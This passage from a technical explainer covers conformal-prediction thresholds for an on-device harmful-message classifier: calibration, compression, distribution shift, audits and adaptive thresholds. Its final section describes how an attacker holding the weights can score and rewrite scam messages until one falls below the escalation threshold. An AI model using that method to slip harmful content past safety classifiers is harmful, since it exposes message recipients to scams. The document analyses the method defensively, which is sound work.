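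If 1% of messages are harmful, a developer has to label about 100,000 random messages to find 999 harmful examples. Using harmful messages that the app has already escalated would take less labelling, but it would break exchangeability by leaving out the low-scoring ones. A few labelling errors can also change the threshold a lot. If ten of the 999 messages are really harmless and have the ten lowest scores, they alone determine the threshold, and the app may escalate almost everything.

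### How much one calibration set can vary

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected. A developer has only one, and its threshold may be too high or too low. If the messages are independent draws from the same source and no scores are tied, the true miss rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. When *α* × (*n* + 1) is a whole number, the standard deviation is

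√(*α* × (1 − *α*) / (*n* + 2))

With 999 calibration messages and a 1% target, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points across calibration sets. About 46% of such sets produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 1%, though rarely far above it.

| Harmful examples | Threshold | Standard deviation of miss rate | Chance that miss rate exceeds 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Lowest score | 0.99 points | 14% |
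| 499 | 5th lowest | 0.44 points | 3% |
| 999 | 10th lowest | 0.31 points | 0.5% |
| 9,999 | 100th lowest | 0.10 points | Almost never |

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes, but low target miss rates may need more. With 1,000 examples, the miss rate's standard deviation is about a tenth of the target when the target is 10%, but nearly a third when it is 1%. The examples must also all be harmful, since harmless ones do not help to estimate the miss rate.

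A developer who wants more certainty can choose a lower *k*. With 999 messages, using the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest gives a 97% chance that the true miss rate is at most 1%. The average miss rate falls to 0.5%, but the app escalates more messages. For at least 95% confidence in a 1% limit, the developer needs at least 299 harmful examples instead of 99.

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that testing the threshold on new messages adds further uncertainty. If the true miss rate is exactly 1%, a test on 1,000 harmful messages will usually find between 4 and 16 misses. Finding 14 misses is therefore little evidence that the threshold is wrong, so a confidence interval is more informative than the observed rate alone.

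### Prediction sets and risk tiers

Conformal prediction usually produces a set of plausible labels for each item. The developer chooses a function *s*(*x*, *y*) that measures how poorly label *y* fits item *x*, such as 1 minus the model's probability for that label. The developer computes this value for every calibration item with its true label and finds *q*, the value at position (1 − *α*) × (*n* + 1) from the lowest, rounded up. The set for a new item contains every label that fits well enough:

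*C*(*x*) = all labels *y* for which *s*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *q*

This set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − *α*, a property called coverage. For harmful messages, *s* is 1 minus the harm score. With 999 harmful messages, *q* is the 990th-lowest value of *s*, which belongs to the message with the tenth-lowest harm score. The set therefore includes "harmful" exactly when a message's harm score reaches the threshold found above.

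The message app can find a second threshold from its harmless calibration messages, above which it drops "harmless" from the set. Together the two thresholds create risk tiers. In the earlier example, harmless messages had logits averaging −3 and harmful ones had logits averaging 1, both with a standard deviation of 1.5. With large calibration sets and a 1% error rate for each label, the tiers would be:

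| Score | Labels in set | Treatment | Share of harmful messages | Share of harmless messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | Harmless | No action | 1% | 63% |
| 0.08 to 0.62 | Both | Server check | 36% | 36% |
| Above 0.62 | Harmful | Human review | 63% | 1% |

A classifier that separates the classes better can produce empty sets, because some messages score too high for a typical harmless message and too low for a typical harmful one. The app should escalate these messages too, since they don't resemble either group.

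Finding a separate threshold for each label is essential when harm is rare. If the developer pooled all messages and only 1% were harmful, sets that always contained just "harmless" would have 99% coverage but miss every harmful message. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the term "label-conditional coverage" for coverage that holds for each label separately. Achieving it with useful sets takes about 1/*α* calibration examples of each label.

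The guarantee limits how many harmful messages end up in the wrong tier, but it doesn't determine what share of a tier is harmful. If 1% of all messages are harmful, the top tier in the table receives 63% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones, so only about 39% of the messages that reach the human reviewer are harmful.

*A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) applies conformal prediction to moderation by people and a classifier working together, including to estimates of how much annotators disagree about a comment. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) uses a simpler mapping than the message app's. The system decides automatically when a set contains one label and sends every other case to a person. The paper compares this with a single threshold chosen by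 cost. If reviewers are always right, review pays for itself when each one costs less than

(cost of the single threshold's errors − cost of the remaining automatic errors) / number of reviews

If the errors from a single threshold cost 400 units, automatic errors under the conformal system cost 100, and the system sends 600 items to reviewers, the two options break even at 0.5 units per review. If reviews cost more than that, the conformal system is more expensive despite its guaranteed miss rate, so the developer still needs to compare costs.

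### Why the guarantee survives compression

In the rank argument, the model is a fixed function that turns messages into scores. The argument therefore applies equally to a full-precision model, a 4-bit model and one with half its weights removed, as long as the developer finishes compressing the model before using the calibration set.

In the example above, a quantization offset of −0.5 would raise the miss rate from 1% to 2.3% if the developer kept the old threshold. Recomputing the threshold restores the 1% limit. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (2026) proves more generally that recomputing the threshold from the quantized system's scores preserves the full guarantee, while keeping the old threshold reduces coverage by a limited amount if scores are not too concentrated near it.

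Using the same calibration set to choose a model and set its threshold breaks the guarantee. For example, a developer might have 20 equally good compressed versions whose scores vary independently, use the same 999 harmful messages to set a threshold for a 1% miss rate on each, and keep the version with the highest threshold. That threshold will tend to be too high by chance, and the version's true miss rate would average about 1.7%. Real versions of one model make similar errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the developer should still use other data to choose between them.

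The same rule covers the quantization sample, the prompt and, when there are more than two labels, the temperature. It doesn't cover the temperature of a two-class classifier, which doesn't affect how messages rank and so can't change which ones fall below the *k*-th lowest score.

### The cost of heavy compression

If compression has made harmful and harmless messages harder to separate, a recomputed threshold can keep the miss rate at 1% only by escalating more harmless messages. In the example, the app escalates 37% of harmless messages. If compression lowers the average harmful logit from 1 to 0 and leaves the harmless logits unchanged, the AUROC falls from 0.970 to 0.921. The threshold then has to fall too, and the app escalates 63% of harmless messages. Huang notes the same problem in poor-quality small models, whose conformal sets tend to contain too many labels to be useful.

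Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, measured this cost in language models. Their method adds a new term to existing rules for choosing which weights to remove. The term estimates how much removing a weight would change the scores that conformal prediction uses:

importance = *w*² × average of (∂*s*/∂*w*)²

Here *w* is the weight, and the derivative measures how quickly the score *s* changes with *w*. The method tends to keep weights with high importance. Shihab and colleagues combined it with two standard pruning rules. Wanda uses the size of each weight and of the activations it multiplies, while SparseGPT is designed to preserve each layer's output.

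They removed half the weights in the pruned layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, without retraining it. They then computed a 90% conformal threshold from about 1,000 fresh examples. The average number of labels in each set was:

| Dataset | Possible labels | Wanda | Wanda with new term | SparseGPT | SparseGPT with new term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 3.86 | 3.52 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
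| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 39.8 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 73.4 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 61.7 |

Coverage was between 90.0% and 90.2% in all 16 cases, so it gave no hint of the differences in set size. On AG News, a procedure that ignored the text and included each label with 90% probability would have produced smaller sets than Wanda did, with 3.6 labels on average. Wanda's sets included a typical wrong label about 99% of the time and the right one only 90% of the time. This is a strange result for a classifier, and it deserves replication. (Shihab and colleagues had already withdrawn some earlier results after an audit found sets that supposedly contained every label but had coverage below 100%.)

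Two further tests included the uncompressed model. After SparseGPT removed half of Llama-3-8B's weights, its average set on DBpedia-14 grew from 4.5 labels to 8.9, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 61%. The new term reduced the average to 7.2 labels. RoBERTa-base, a much smaller text classifier, lost only three percentage points of accuracy when Shihab and colleagues removed its smallest weights, but its average set grew from 1.43 labels to 2.31, which the new term reduced to 1.88. Larger sets would mean more escalations in a two-class harm classifier. If it had no empty sets, an average of 1.36 labels would mean that 36% of messages get both labels and go to the server.

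Much of the improvement came simply from using labelled gradients. On DBpedia-14, combining Wanda with an older gradient measure gave sets of 9.2 labels, almost as small as the new method's 9.0, and higher accuracy (35% against 30%). A variant that concentrated on labels near the conformal threshold reduced the sets to 8.4 labels but took nearly nine times as long as plain Wanda. Yang and colleagues' Doubt-Preserving Quantization similarly chooses doubtful examples for the quantization sample.

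Shihab and colleagues also prove a bound on how far compression can move a conformal threshold. If no score changes by more than *ε*, the *k*-th lowest score changes by at most *ε*. The same reasoning applies to logits. If no message's logit moves by more than 0.3, the threshold moves by at most 0.3, so every message the compressed model escalates had an original logit no more than 0.6 below the old threshold. In the running example, the share of harmless messages that the app escalates could rise from 37% to at most 52%. But *ε* must hold for every message, and quantization noise is usually small but occasionally large, so a realistic *ε* may be too big for the bound to be useful.

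### Keeping inputs on the device when the cloud model would agree

*Reliable Inference in Edge-Cloud Model Cascades via Conformal Alignment* (Huang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal methods to decide which inputs a small model can handle without help from a larger one in the cloud. The small model produces a set of labels for each input. The set is acceptable if the cloud model assigns its labels a total probability of at least the required level, such as 80%.

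On the device, the cloud model's probabilities are unavailable, so the system has to predict which sets are acceptable:

1. Before deployment, the developer runs both models on a collection of reference inputs and records how much cloud probability each of the small model's sets contains. This requires no human labels.
2. The developer uses some of these inputs to train a predictor of that probability and keeps the rest for validation. In the experiments, the predictor's only input was the small model's own estimate of how likely its set was to contain the right label.
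3. When a batch of new inputs arrives, the system mixes them with the validation inputs and ranks them all by predicted cloud probability.
4. Starting with the lowest, it removes one input at a time and estimates what share of the remaining new inputs have unacceptable sets.
5. It stops when the estimate is no higher than a chosen limit, *δ*. The remaining new inputs stay on the device, and the cloud model handles the ones it removed.

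The estimate in step 4 is

(*m* / (1 + *v*)) × (1 + *b*) / *r*

where *m* is the number of new inputs in the batch, *v* is the number of validation inputs, *b* is the number of unacceptable validation inputs that remain, and *r* is the number of new inputs that remain.

Suppose there are 100 new inputs, 500 validation inputs and a limit of 10%. When 60 new inputs and 40 unacceptable validation inputs remain, the estimate is (100/501) × (41/60), or 13.6%, so the system continues. When 50 new inputs and 24 unacceptable validation inputs remain, the estimate is 9.98%, so the system stops and keeps those 50 new inputs on the device.

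The proof again uses exchangeability. Unacceptable inputs from the batch are as likely to come early or late in the ranking as unacceptable inputs from the validation set. Removing inputs in order therefore does not, on average, raise the ratio of unacceptable batch inputs to one plus the number of unacceptable validation inputs, however the system decides when to stop. Averaged over many batches, at most a fraction *δ* of the inputs kept on the device have unacceptable sets. The guarantee still holds with a poor predictor, but more inputs go to the cloud.

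Huang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100 images with a required level of 80%. They compared it with the usual confidence rule, which uses a fixed threshold of 1 − *δ*. The small model was overconfident, and the fixed rule often failed to reach the target share of acceptable sets. On average over 200 random splits of the data, the conformal method met every target from 60% to 95%.

The number of escalations depended on how the small model built its sets. The smallest sets that reached 80% by the model's own estimate led to the most escalations. Ordinary conformal sets were larger and led to fewer. Localized conformal sets, which give more weight to calibration images similar to the new one, were the largest and led to the fewest.

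The comparison favours the conformal method because Huang and colleagues took the fixed confidence threshold directly from the target, without tuning it on data. Chen chose a threshold on validation items, which shows that developers can do better, though without the same guarantee. The two image classifiers also had the same basic architecture, but the cloud version was Bayesian, with a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The test therefore mainly concerned a difference in calibration rather than size.

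In a test with language models, the two models differed more clearly in size, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both answered multiple-choice questions about telecommunications. The smaller model was slightly underconfident, so the fixed rule met its targets but sent many questions to the cloud unnecessarily. At a target of 75%, the conformal method reduced escalations by about 60%, but its prediction sets were about 20% larger than the cloud model's.

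In all these tests, the guarantee is for agreement with the cloud model, and Huang and colleagues explicitly do not claim coverage of the true labels. The large model's mistakes carry over, as they do with Huang's correction for distilled models, so a scam that the cloud model classifies as harmless can stay on the phone unchecked.

Even with a perfect cloud model, *δ* does not limit the miss rate. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and the device keeps 9,000 messages and 5% of their sets are unacceptable, those 450 messages could include all the harmful ones. Operators who care about misses still need a threshold based on calibration messages whose true label is harmful. The method also processes messages in batches, while a phone has to decide about each message as it arrives. Huang and colleagues leave guarantees for a continuous stream to future work.

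### Guarantees for groups and for single messages

The basic conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all messages of the kind the developer calibrated on. An overall miss rate of 1% could combine a rate of 0.2% for the 90% of harmful messages in English with 8.2% for the 10% in other languages. People who receive messages in those other languages would have much weaker protection than the overall rate suggests.

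Mondrian conformal prediction solves this by calibrating each group separately. The developer defines the groups in advance and sets each group's threshold using only that group's harmful messages. Each group then has its own 1% guarantee but needs at least 99 harmful examples. If the developer has only 40 in one language, the app must either escalate every message in that language or accept a higher miss rate there, such as 5%, for which *k* would be 2.

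The app can identify a message's language before it chooses a threshold, but not the type of scam, because it has not yet determined whether the message is a scam. It can still maintain the 1% guarantee for each type by computing a threshold for every type and using the lowest. A single type that the classifier handles badly would then increase escalations across all messages.

A guarantee for every individual message would be much stronger, but Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is essentially impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem applies when inputs vary continuously, so that a new input almost never exactly matches one in the calibration data. A method that guaranteed a miss rate of at most 1% for every input and every data distribution would have to escalate every input with a probability of at least 99%, which is no better than escalating 99% of messages at random.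 This is because an unseen message could always be an exception to any pattern in the calibration data.

An intermediate goal is to protect every group above a certain size, without naming the groups in advance. To keep the miss rate at or below 1% in any group that contains at least a tenth of all harmful messages, the developer can set the overall target to 0.1%. Even if all the misses fell in one such group, its miss rate would be at most 1%. This target requires at least 999 harmful examples. In the running example, the app would escalate 66% of harmless messages instead of 37%. For numerical predictions, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better than lowering the overall target in this way without assumptions about the data.

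None of these guarantees holds when a sender searches for a harmful message with a low score, because that message is not exchangeable with the calibration set. Robust conformal prediction addresses a limited version of this problem by allowing for small changes to the input.

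## Keeping thresholds valid after deployment

A conformal guarantee holds only while new messages resemble the calibration set, and a threshold chosen by weighing missed harm against false alarms works only while scores match harm rates. After release, harm can become rarer or more common, the inputs can change, and the same model can produce different scores on different phones. Operators can often correct for these problems once they notice them, but they are hard to notice because nobody checks the messages that the app doesn't escalate.

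### When harm becomes rarer or more common

Developers often calibrate on data with a much larger share of harmful messages than real traffic has. If π is that share, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message *x* is harmful:

P(harmful | *x*) / P(harmless | *x*) = [P(*x* | harmful) / P(*x* | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor compares how often harmful and harmless messages look like *x*. If it stays the same and only π changes, the odds change in proportion to π / (1 − π). The logit of a calibrated score is the logarithm of these odds, so the correction is an addition:

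*z*<sub>new</sub> = *z*<sub>old</sub> + ln(π<sub>new</sub> / (1 − π<sub>new</sub>)) − ln(π<sub>old</sub> / (1 − π<sub>old</sub>))

If half of the calibration messages are harmful, the last term is ln(1), or 0. If only 1 real message in 1,000 is harmful, the middle term is ln(1/999), or −6.9. Every logit therefore has to fall by 6.9.

| Original score | Original logit | Corrected logit | Corrected chance of harm |
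|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | −8.29 | 0.025% |
| 0.5 | 0 | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| 0.953 | 3.01 | −3.89 | 2% |
| 0.996 | 5.52 | −1.39 | 20% |

Without the correction, a threshold of 0.2 would escalate messages with a 1 in 4,000 chance of being harmful. An operator who wants to escalate at a 20% chance needs a threshold of 0.996 on the original scores.

If harmful messages become more common and the threshold stays the same, more of them will go unescalated. Suppose the harmful share rises from 1% to 5%, which adds 1.65 to every logit. A message that scored 0.02 now has a 10% chance of being harmful. If escalation is worthwhile at a 2% chance of harm, the threshold on the original scores should fall from 0.02 to 0.004.

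A conformal threshold keeps its miss rate when only π changes, because it depends only on the scores of harmful messages. But the mix of messages the server receives does change. In the running example, the app escalates 99% of harmful messages and 37% of harmless ones. If half of all messages are harmful, 73% of the messages the server receives are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the server checks about 370 harmless messages for each harmful one.

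This kind of change is usually called *label shift*. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) describes it as a change in the shares of the classes while the inputs within each class stay the same. A new type of scam breaks this assumption because it changes what harmful messages look like. The operator also has to know the new share of harmful messages, which is hard to infer from the escalation rate. In the running example, a rise in that share from 0.1% to 1% would raise the escalation rate only from 37.1% to 37.6%.

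### When images get worse

Dark or blurred photographs can change a model's scores even when the rate of harm stays the same. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested this with three versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Each version had to choose the name of the dish in 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous then degraded the same photographs in six ways, including glare, low light, motion blur and heavy compression, at three levels of severity. The study measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

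Across all conditions, quantizing the two-billion-parameter version from 16 to 4 bits lowered its accuracy only from 90.4% to 88.8%, but its confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.80. The 4-bit version with seven billion parameters did better on both measures, with 93.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.98.

For the two 4-bit models, Ferdous also set a threshold on the clean photographs, so that each model answered 90% of them and deferred the rest. Keeping that threshold for the degraded photographs gave these results at the highest severity:

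| Model | Condition | Answered without deferring | Wrong answers, as share of all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, 4-bit | Clean | 90% | 2% |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | Low light | 48% | 6% |
| 2 billion, 4-bit | Glare | 65% | 12% |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | Clean | 90% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | Low light | 39% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 4-bit | Glare | 44% | 0% |

The larger model became less confident as the photographs got worse and deferred more than half of them, while the smaller one stayed confident in many wrong answers. With 100 photographs per condition, though, zero errors is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%. Severe low light also reduced the larger model's accuracy to 80%. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before relying on any confidence threshold.

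A harm classifier may not fail as safely as the larger model did. Ferdous's rule escalates when the model's output is uncertain, but a rule based on a harm score escalates only when the model detects signs of harm. If glare hides those signs, the score can fall below 0.2, and the image then stays on the phone.

Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared a 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters and a 16-bit SmolVLM2 with 500 million. On 100 images that both models had answered correctly, blurring the images caused each model to make three errors. The 16-bit version of Qwen scored 97% before and after blurring. Erol reads this as a sign that quantization increases sensitivity to blur, but the selection of images weakens the comparison. The 4-bit Qwen started at 100% because the images were chosen from those it had answered correctly, so its score could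 not rise, while the 16-bit Qwen could offset new errors by correcting some of its original three.

A change of task had a much larger effect, even on clean images. The 4-bit model had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about images, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct, so no threshold could usefully separate them. SmolVLM2 was overconfident on the same questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 22.8%, and underconfident when writing captions, with an ECE of 43.1%. (The caption result depends on a lenient test, which accepted any caption that shared one significant word with the reference.)

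### When the same model runs on different devices

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) mounted five phones in front of a screen and had each photograph the same pictures of everyday objects. They classified all the photographs with one model, MobileNetV2. Its accuracy was similar for every phone, between 59% and 64%, but for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it classified at least one phone's photograph correctly and another's incorrectly.

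To find the cause, Cidon and colleagues varied one step at a time. Converting the same raw photographs with two different programs, as a stand-in for the phones' own image processing, produced conflicting results for 14% of them. Changing the file format did so for 9.7%, and changing the level of JPEG compression did so for 7.6%. When five phones were given identical image files, results conflicted for only 0.64%. The researchers traced those conflicts to the way the phones decoded JPEG files, and found none when they used PNG files.

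Processors matter more once a model is quantized. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same 8-bit image classifier, with the same scales, on several chips. Two chips that used the same integer kernel, the low-level routine for the arithmetic, gave the same top answer on all 1,000 test images. Chips with different kernels agreed on only 958 to 965. The 32-bit version gave matching answers for all 1,000 images on every chip where Shin tested it, which fits the earlier finding that processors made little difference. Accuracy again did not reveal the disagreements, because they corrected about as many errors as they introduced.

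Shin found a much worse failure on a Qualcomm chip, which ignored the scales in the file. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5% without any error message. Quantizing with Qualcomm's own software restored it to 73.5%. Shin tested one unit of each device, so the exact rates may not hold for other units or models.

Other comparisons found differences between platforms that varied widely in size. *Mind the Gap* (2025) ran 87,840 models on several platforms and found that 0.2% gave different outputs on AMD hardware than on the baseline platform, compared with 14.1% on a Mac. *MLVC* (2026), a study of video compression, found no two graphics processors or neural accelerators that gave identical outputs, even for a simple network. Differences between one manufacturer's chips can be negligible. In *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), a classifier trained separately on Apple's M1, M2 and M5 chips reached accuracies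 of 90.8%, 90.8% and 90.7%.

Software settings can also change scores. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, then varied only how they were run. Switching from 32-bit numbers to a 16-bit format changed 3.1% of decisions based on fixed thresholds. Changing the padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch the same length, changed 18.5%. Padding mainly affected classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, because it shifted the position number of every real word.

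Kasa and colleagues also tested a classifier on two phones, a Galaxy S25 and a Pixel 8a. When the 8-bit version computed its activation scale separately for each batch, replacing the seven other texts in the batch changed every message's score, though by less than 0.005 on the phones' main processors. With a fixed scale, the scores did not change.

For text, developers can handle these differences without new labels by running the same labelled messages on each type of device and software version, then setting a separate threshold for each. Cameras require more work, because developers have to photograph the test scenes again with each phone. Training can also reduce these differences. Cidon and colleagues trained the model to treat matching iPhone and Samsung photographs alike, which lowered conflicting results between the two phones from 7.2% to 3.9%.

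### Misses that nobody sees

The operator can't measure the miss rate without checking some messages below the threshold. Suppose the app scores 100,000 messages and escalates 1,000, of which the server finds 200 harmful. The miss rate is about 5% if 10 of the other 99,000 messages are harmful and 50% if 200 are, but the server's records are the same in both cases.

A random sample of those messages solves the problem. (Random checks can also deter senders, but here their purpose is measurement.) If a share *p* of the unescalated messages is harmful, a sample of *n* contains no harmful ones with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

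*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

If reviewers check 3,000 messages and find no harm, the harmful share is below about 0.1%. This bound assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful message, and it rises to about 0.125% if they recognize only 80%. If they find one harmful message among the 3,000, the bound is about 0.16% even with perfect reviewers.

A harmful share of 0.1% among the 99,000 unescalated messages would mean 99 misses. With 200 harmful messages caught, the miss rate could be as high as 33%. To show that the app missed no more than two, a miss rate of about 1%, reviewers would have to check about 63% of the unescalated messages and find no harmful ones.

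Operators can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling some score ranges more heavily. Suppose 4,000 of the 99,000 messages score just below the threshold. Reviewers could check 1,500 of these and 1,500 of the other 95,000. Each harmful message they found would then represent about 2.7 misses in the first group and about 63 in the second. They would still need to sample the second group because new kinds of harm can score far below the threshold, as many new attacks did in Majhi and colleagues' test of a jailbreak detector.

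Such audits conflict with on-device privacy. The app keeps low-scoring messages on the phone because they are probably harmless and private, but an audit sends some of them to strangers for review. If 0.1% of these messages are harmful, about 2,997 of every 3,000 reviewed are harmless. With a larger user base, fewer of each user's messages need to be reviewed. If a million users each receive 30 messages a day, reviewing one message in 10,000 gives 3,000 a day, which is about one message per user per year.

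Operators can instead ask for volunteers, but the bound then applies only to the volunteers' messages, and volunteers may receive different scams than people who refuse. User reports intrude less on privacy, but they omit scams that victims never recognize. Phones could also send only the number of messages in each score range. The operator could then see that something had shifted, but not whether the low-scoring messages were harmful.

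### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to keep the error rate near its target even when the data change unpredictably. The method replaces the fixed target *α* in the conformal calculation with a working level *α*<sub>*t*</sub>, which it updates after each outcome:

*α*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ* × (*α* − err<sub>*t*</sub>)

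For the message app, *t* counts harmful messages, and err<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the app missed message *t* and 0 if it caught it. The step size *γ* sets how fast the level moves. A miss lowers the level and therefore the threshold, while a catch raises the level slightly.

With a target of 1%, 999 harmful calibration messages and a *γ* of 0.005 (the value Gibbs and Candès used with a 10% target), the app starts with the tenth-lowest calibration score as its threshold. One miss lowers the level from 0.01 to 0.00505, and the threshold falls to the fifth-lowest score. A second miss immediately afterwards lowers the level to 0.0001. The app then has to escalate everything until it has caught 18 more harmful messages, because each catch raises the level by only 0.00005. A smaller *γ* would avoid such jumps but respond more slowly to real changes.

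The long-run guarantee needs no assumption about the data. Whenever the level falls below 0, the app escalates everything and can't miss, so the level rises again. A similar argument stops it from rising far above 1. Because the level stays within these limits, the miss rate over *T* harmful messages can differ from the target by at most

(max(*α*<sub>1</sub>, 1 − *α*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*) / (*T* × *γ*)

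With the settings above, the bound is two percentage points after 10,000 harmful messages, which is loose for a 1% target. The method can do much better in practice. Gibbs and Candès applied it to forecasts of stock volatility, where it kept coverage near 90% for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed level did not.

The update requires the true label after every prediction. If the app receives labels only for escalated messages, the only harmful messages it has labels for are those it caught, so err<sub>*t*</sub> is always 0 and the threshold keeps rising. The working level would double to 2% after 200 catches and reach 6% after 1,000. The app would miss more and more harmful messages without recording any errors.

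Several extensions relax this requirement. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adapts the method to labels that arrive only occasionally, and *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) updates only when someone reveals a label. The app would have to get those labels from a random audit that is equally likely to include caught and missed messages. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a case closer to ordinary escalation, in which the system receives the true label only if its prediction set contains it. In that case, a missing label means the system made a mistake, whereas in the message app it usually means that the message was harmless.

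Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the system never gets a label for any item it handles itself. It sends a random fraction of items, *T*<sup>−1/3</sup>, for labelling and uses the answers to estimate how every candidate threshold would have performed. With *M* candidates, its expected coverage is at least

*β* − (2 × √ln(*M*) + 1) / *T*<sup>1/3</sup>

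where the operator chooses *β*. For a million messages and 32 candidates, the system requests labels for 1% of messages, and coverage could be 4.7 percentage points below *β*. Reducing that gap to one point would take about 100 million messages. The guarantee also covers all messages together, so when harm is rare it does not limit the miss rate.

In a test on prompts in 14 safety categories, Skalse and colleagues used labels for about 5% of the prompts. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, achieved the same coverage with somewhat smaller prediction sets. Skalse and colleagues' guarantee holds for a hostile sequence of inputs if the sender fixes it in advance, but not if the sender reacts to what the system does.

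Delayed labels cause a different problem. If a label arrives *τ* steps late, the update becomes

*α*<sub>*t*+*τ*</sub> = *α*<sub>*t*</sub> + *γ* × (*α* − err<sub>*t*</sub>)

With a delay of five steps, the app computes the sixth level from the first level and its outcome, the eleventh from the sixth, and so on. The second, seventh and twelfth levels form another chain. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that with a delay of *τ* steps the method behaves like *τ* separate sequences, each updated only once every *τ* steps. The long-run bound becomes about *τ* times looser. In the example above, a delay of ten harmful messages would widen it from 2 to about 20 percentage points.

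If the operator instead applies every late label to one shared level, the threshold can overshoot. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the system makes several predictions before it sees the effect of an update. Five scams might get through before the first victim complains, and the five reports would then lower the threshold five times, even if the first reduction was enough.

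For the message app, the delay also depends on the outcome. The server confirms a caught scam within seconds, but the victim of a missed one may not notice the loss for weeks. In the meantime, the catches push the threshold up. An operator can avoid this bias by holding back every update for the same fixed period, but the threshold then responds later to a real change. A single phone also receives too few scams to adjust its own threshold, so a server would have to pool the outcomes and send out new thresholds, as Chrome's phishing detector already does with each new model.

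## Whether an attacker with the weights can stay below a fixed threshold

The methods for keeping thresholds valid after release mostly assume that senders don't choose their messages by score. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can do this by scoring a message, changing it and scoring it again before sending it.

### The evasion condition

The admissible set *A*(*x*) of an item *x* contains every altered version that would still serve the attacker's purpose. For a scam message, that means every version that could still persuade the victim to pay. An attacker can evade a threshold *t* for this item if and only if

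min { *s*(*x*′) : *x*′ in *A*(*x*) } < *t*

Suppose the lowest-scoring version of a scam scores 0.12. The attacker can then evade a threshold of 0.2 but not a threshold of 0.1, however many versions they try. For any item whose lowest score is above zero, some fixed threshold is therefore low enough to catch every version, although it may be so low that the app escalates almost everything.

Having the weights makes it easier to find a low-scoring version of an item, but doesn't change the lowest score an attacker can reach. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes the attacker's problem as minimizing the classifier's output within a maximum distance from the original item. The paper warns that a search can get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though much lower scores exist elsewhere. A successful search proves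 that an attacker can stay below the threshold, but a failed search doesn't prove that this is impossible. Proving that requires a certified bound, which is a guaranteed lower limit on the score.

### What the attacker can change

Many studies of altered inputs allow only changes too small for a person to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers face this restriction. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to avoid automatic detection, because viewers will tolerate it. Other attackers have less freedom. Biggio and colleagues note that an attacker can add content to a malicious PDF but cannot feasibly remove any.

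A scammer can send any message that carries the required content and doesn't have to start from a particular one. Gilmer and colleagues call this a content-constrained input. The admissible set therefore includes every workable scam the attacker could write.

A low miss rate offers little protection against an attacker who has the weights. Suppose the app misses 1% of scams. If a scammer writes 300 messages and scores them all, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 95%. This assumes that the messages are independent and resemble those in the calibration set. The scammer can then send that message to thousands of people.

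### Sending to a device and controlling it

A scammer who sends messages to other people's phones controls only the classifier's input. Someone who controls the phone can skip the classifier, replace it or report a false score, whatever the threshold is. Checks on the server or on the recipient's phone can still catch what that person sends.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, assume that attackers can study an app on their own phones but cannot modify the victim's. One of the models they examined detects images unsuitable for work and appears in 19 social and video apps. They suggest that a sender could alter an image to get it past this detector on the recipient's phone. Even a sender who can disable the detector on their own phone might find it more practical to alter the image, because the server or the recipient's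 app could still block the original.

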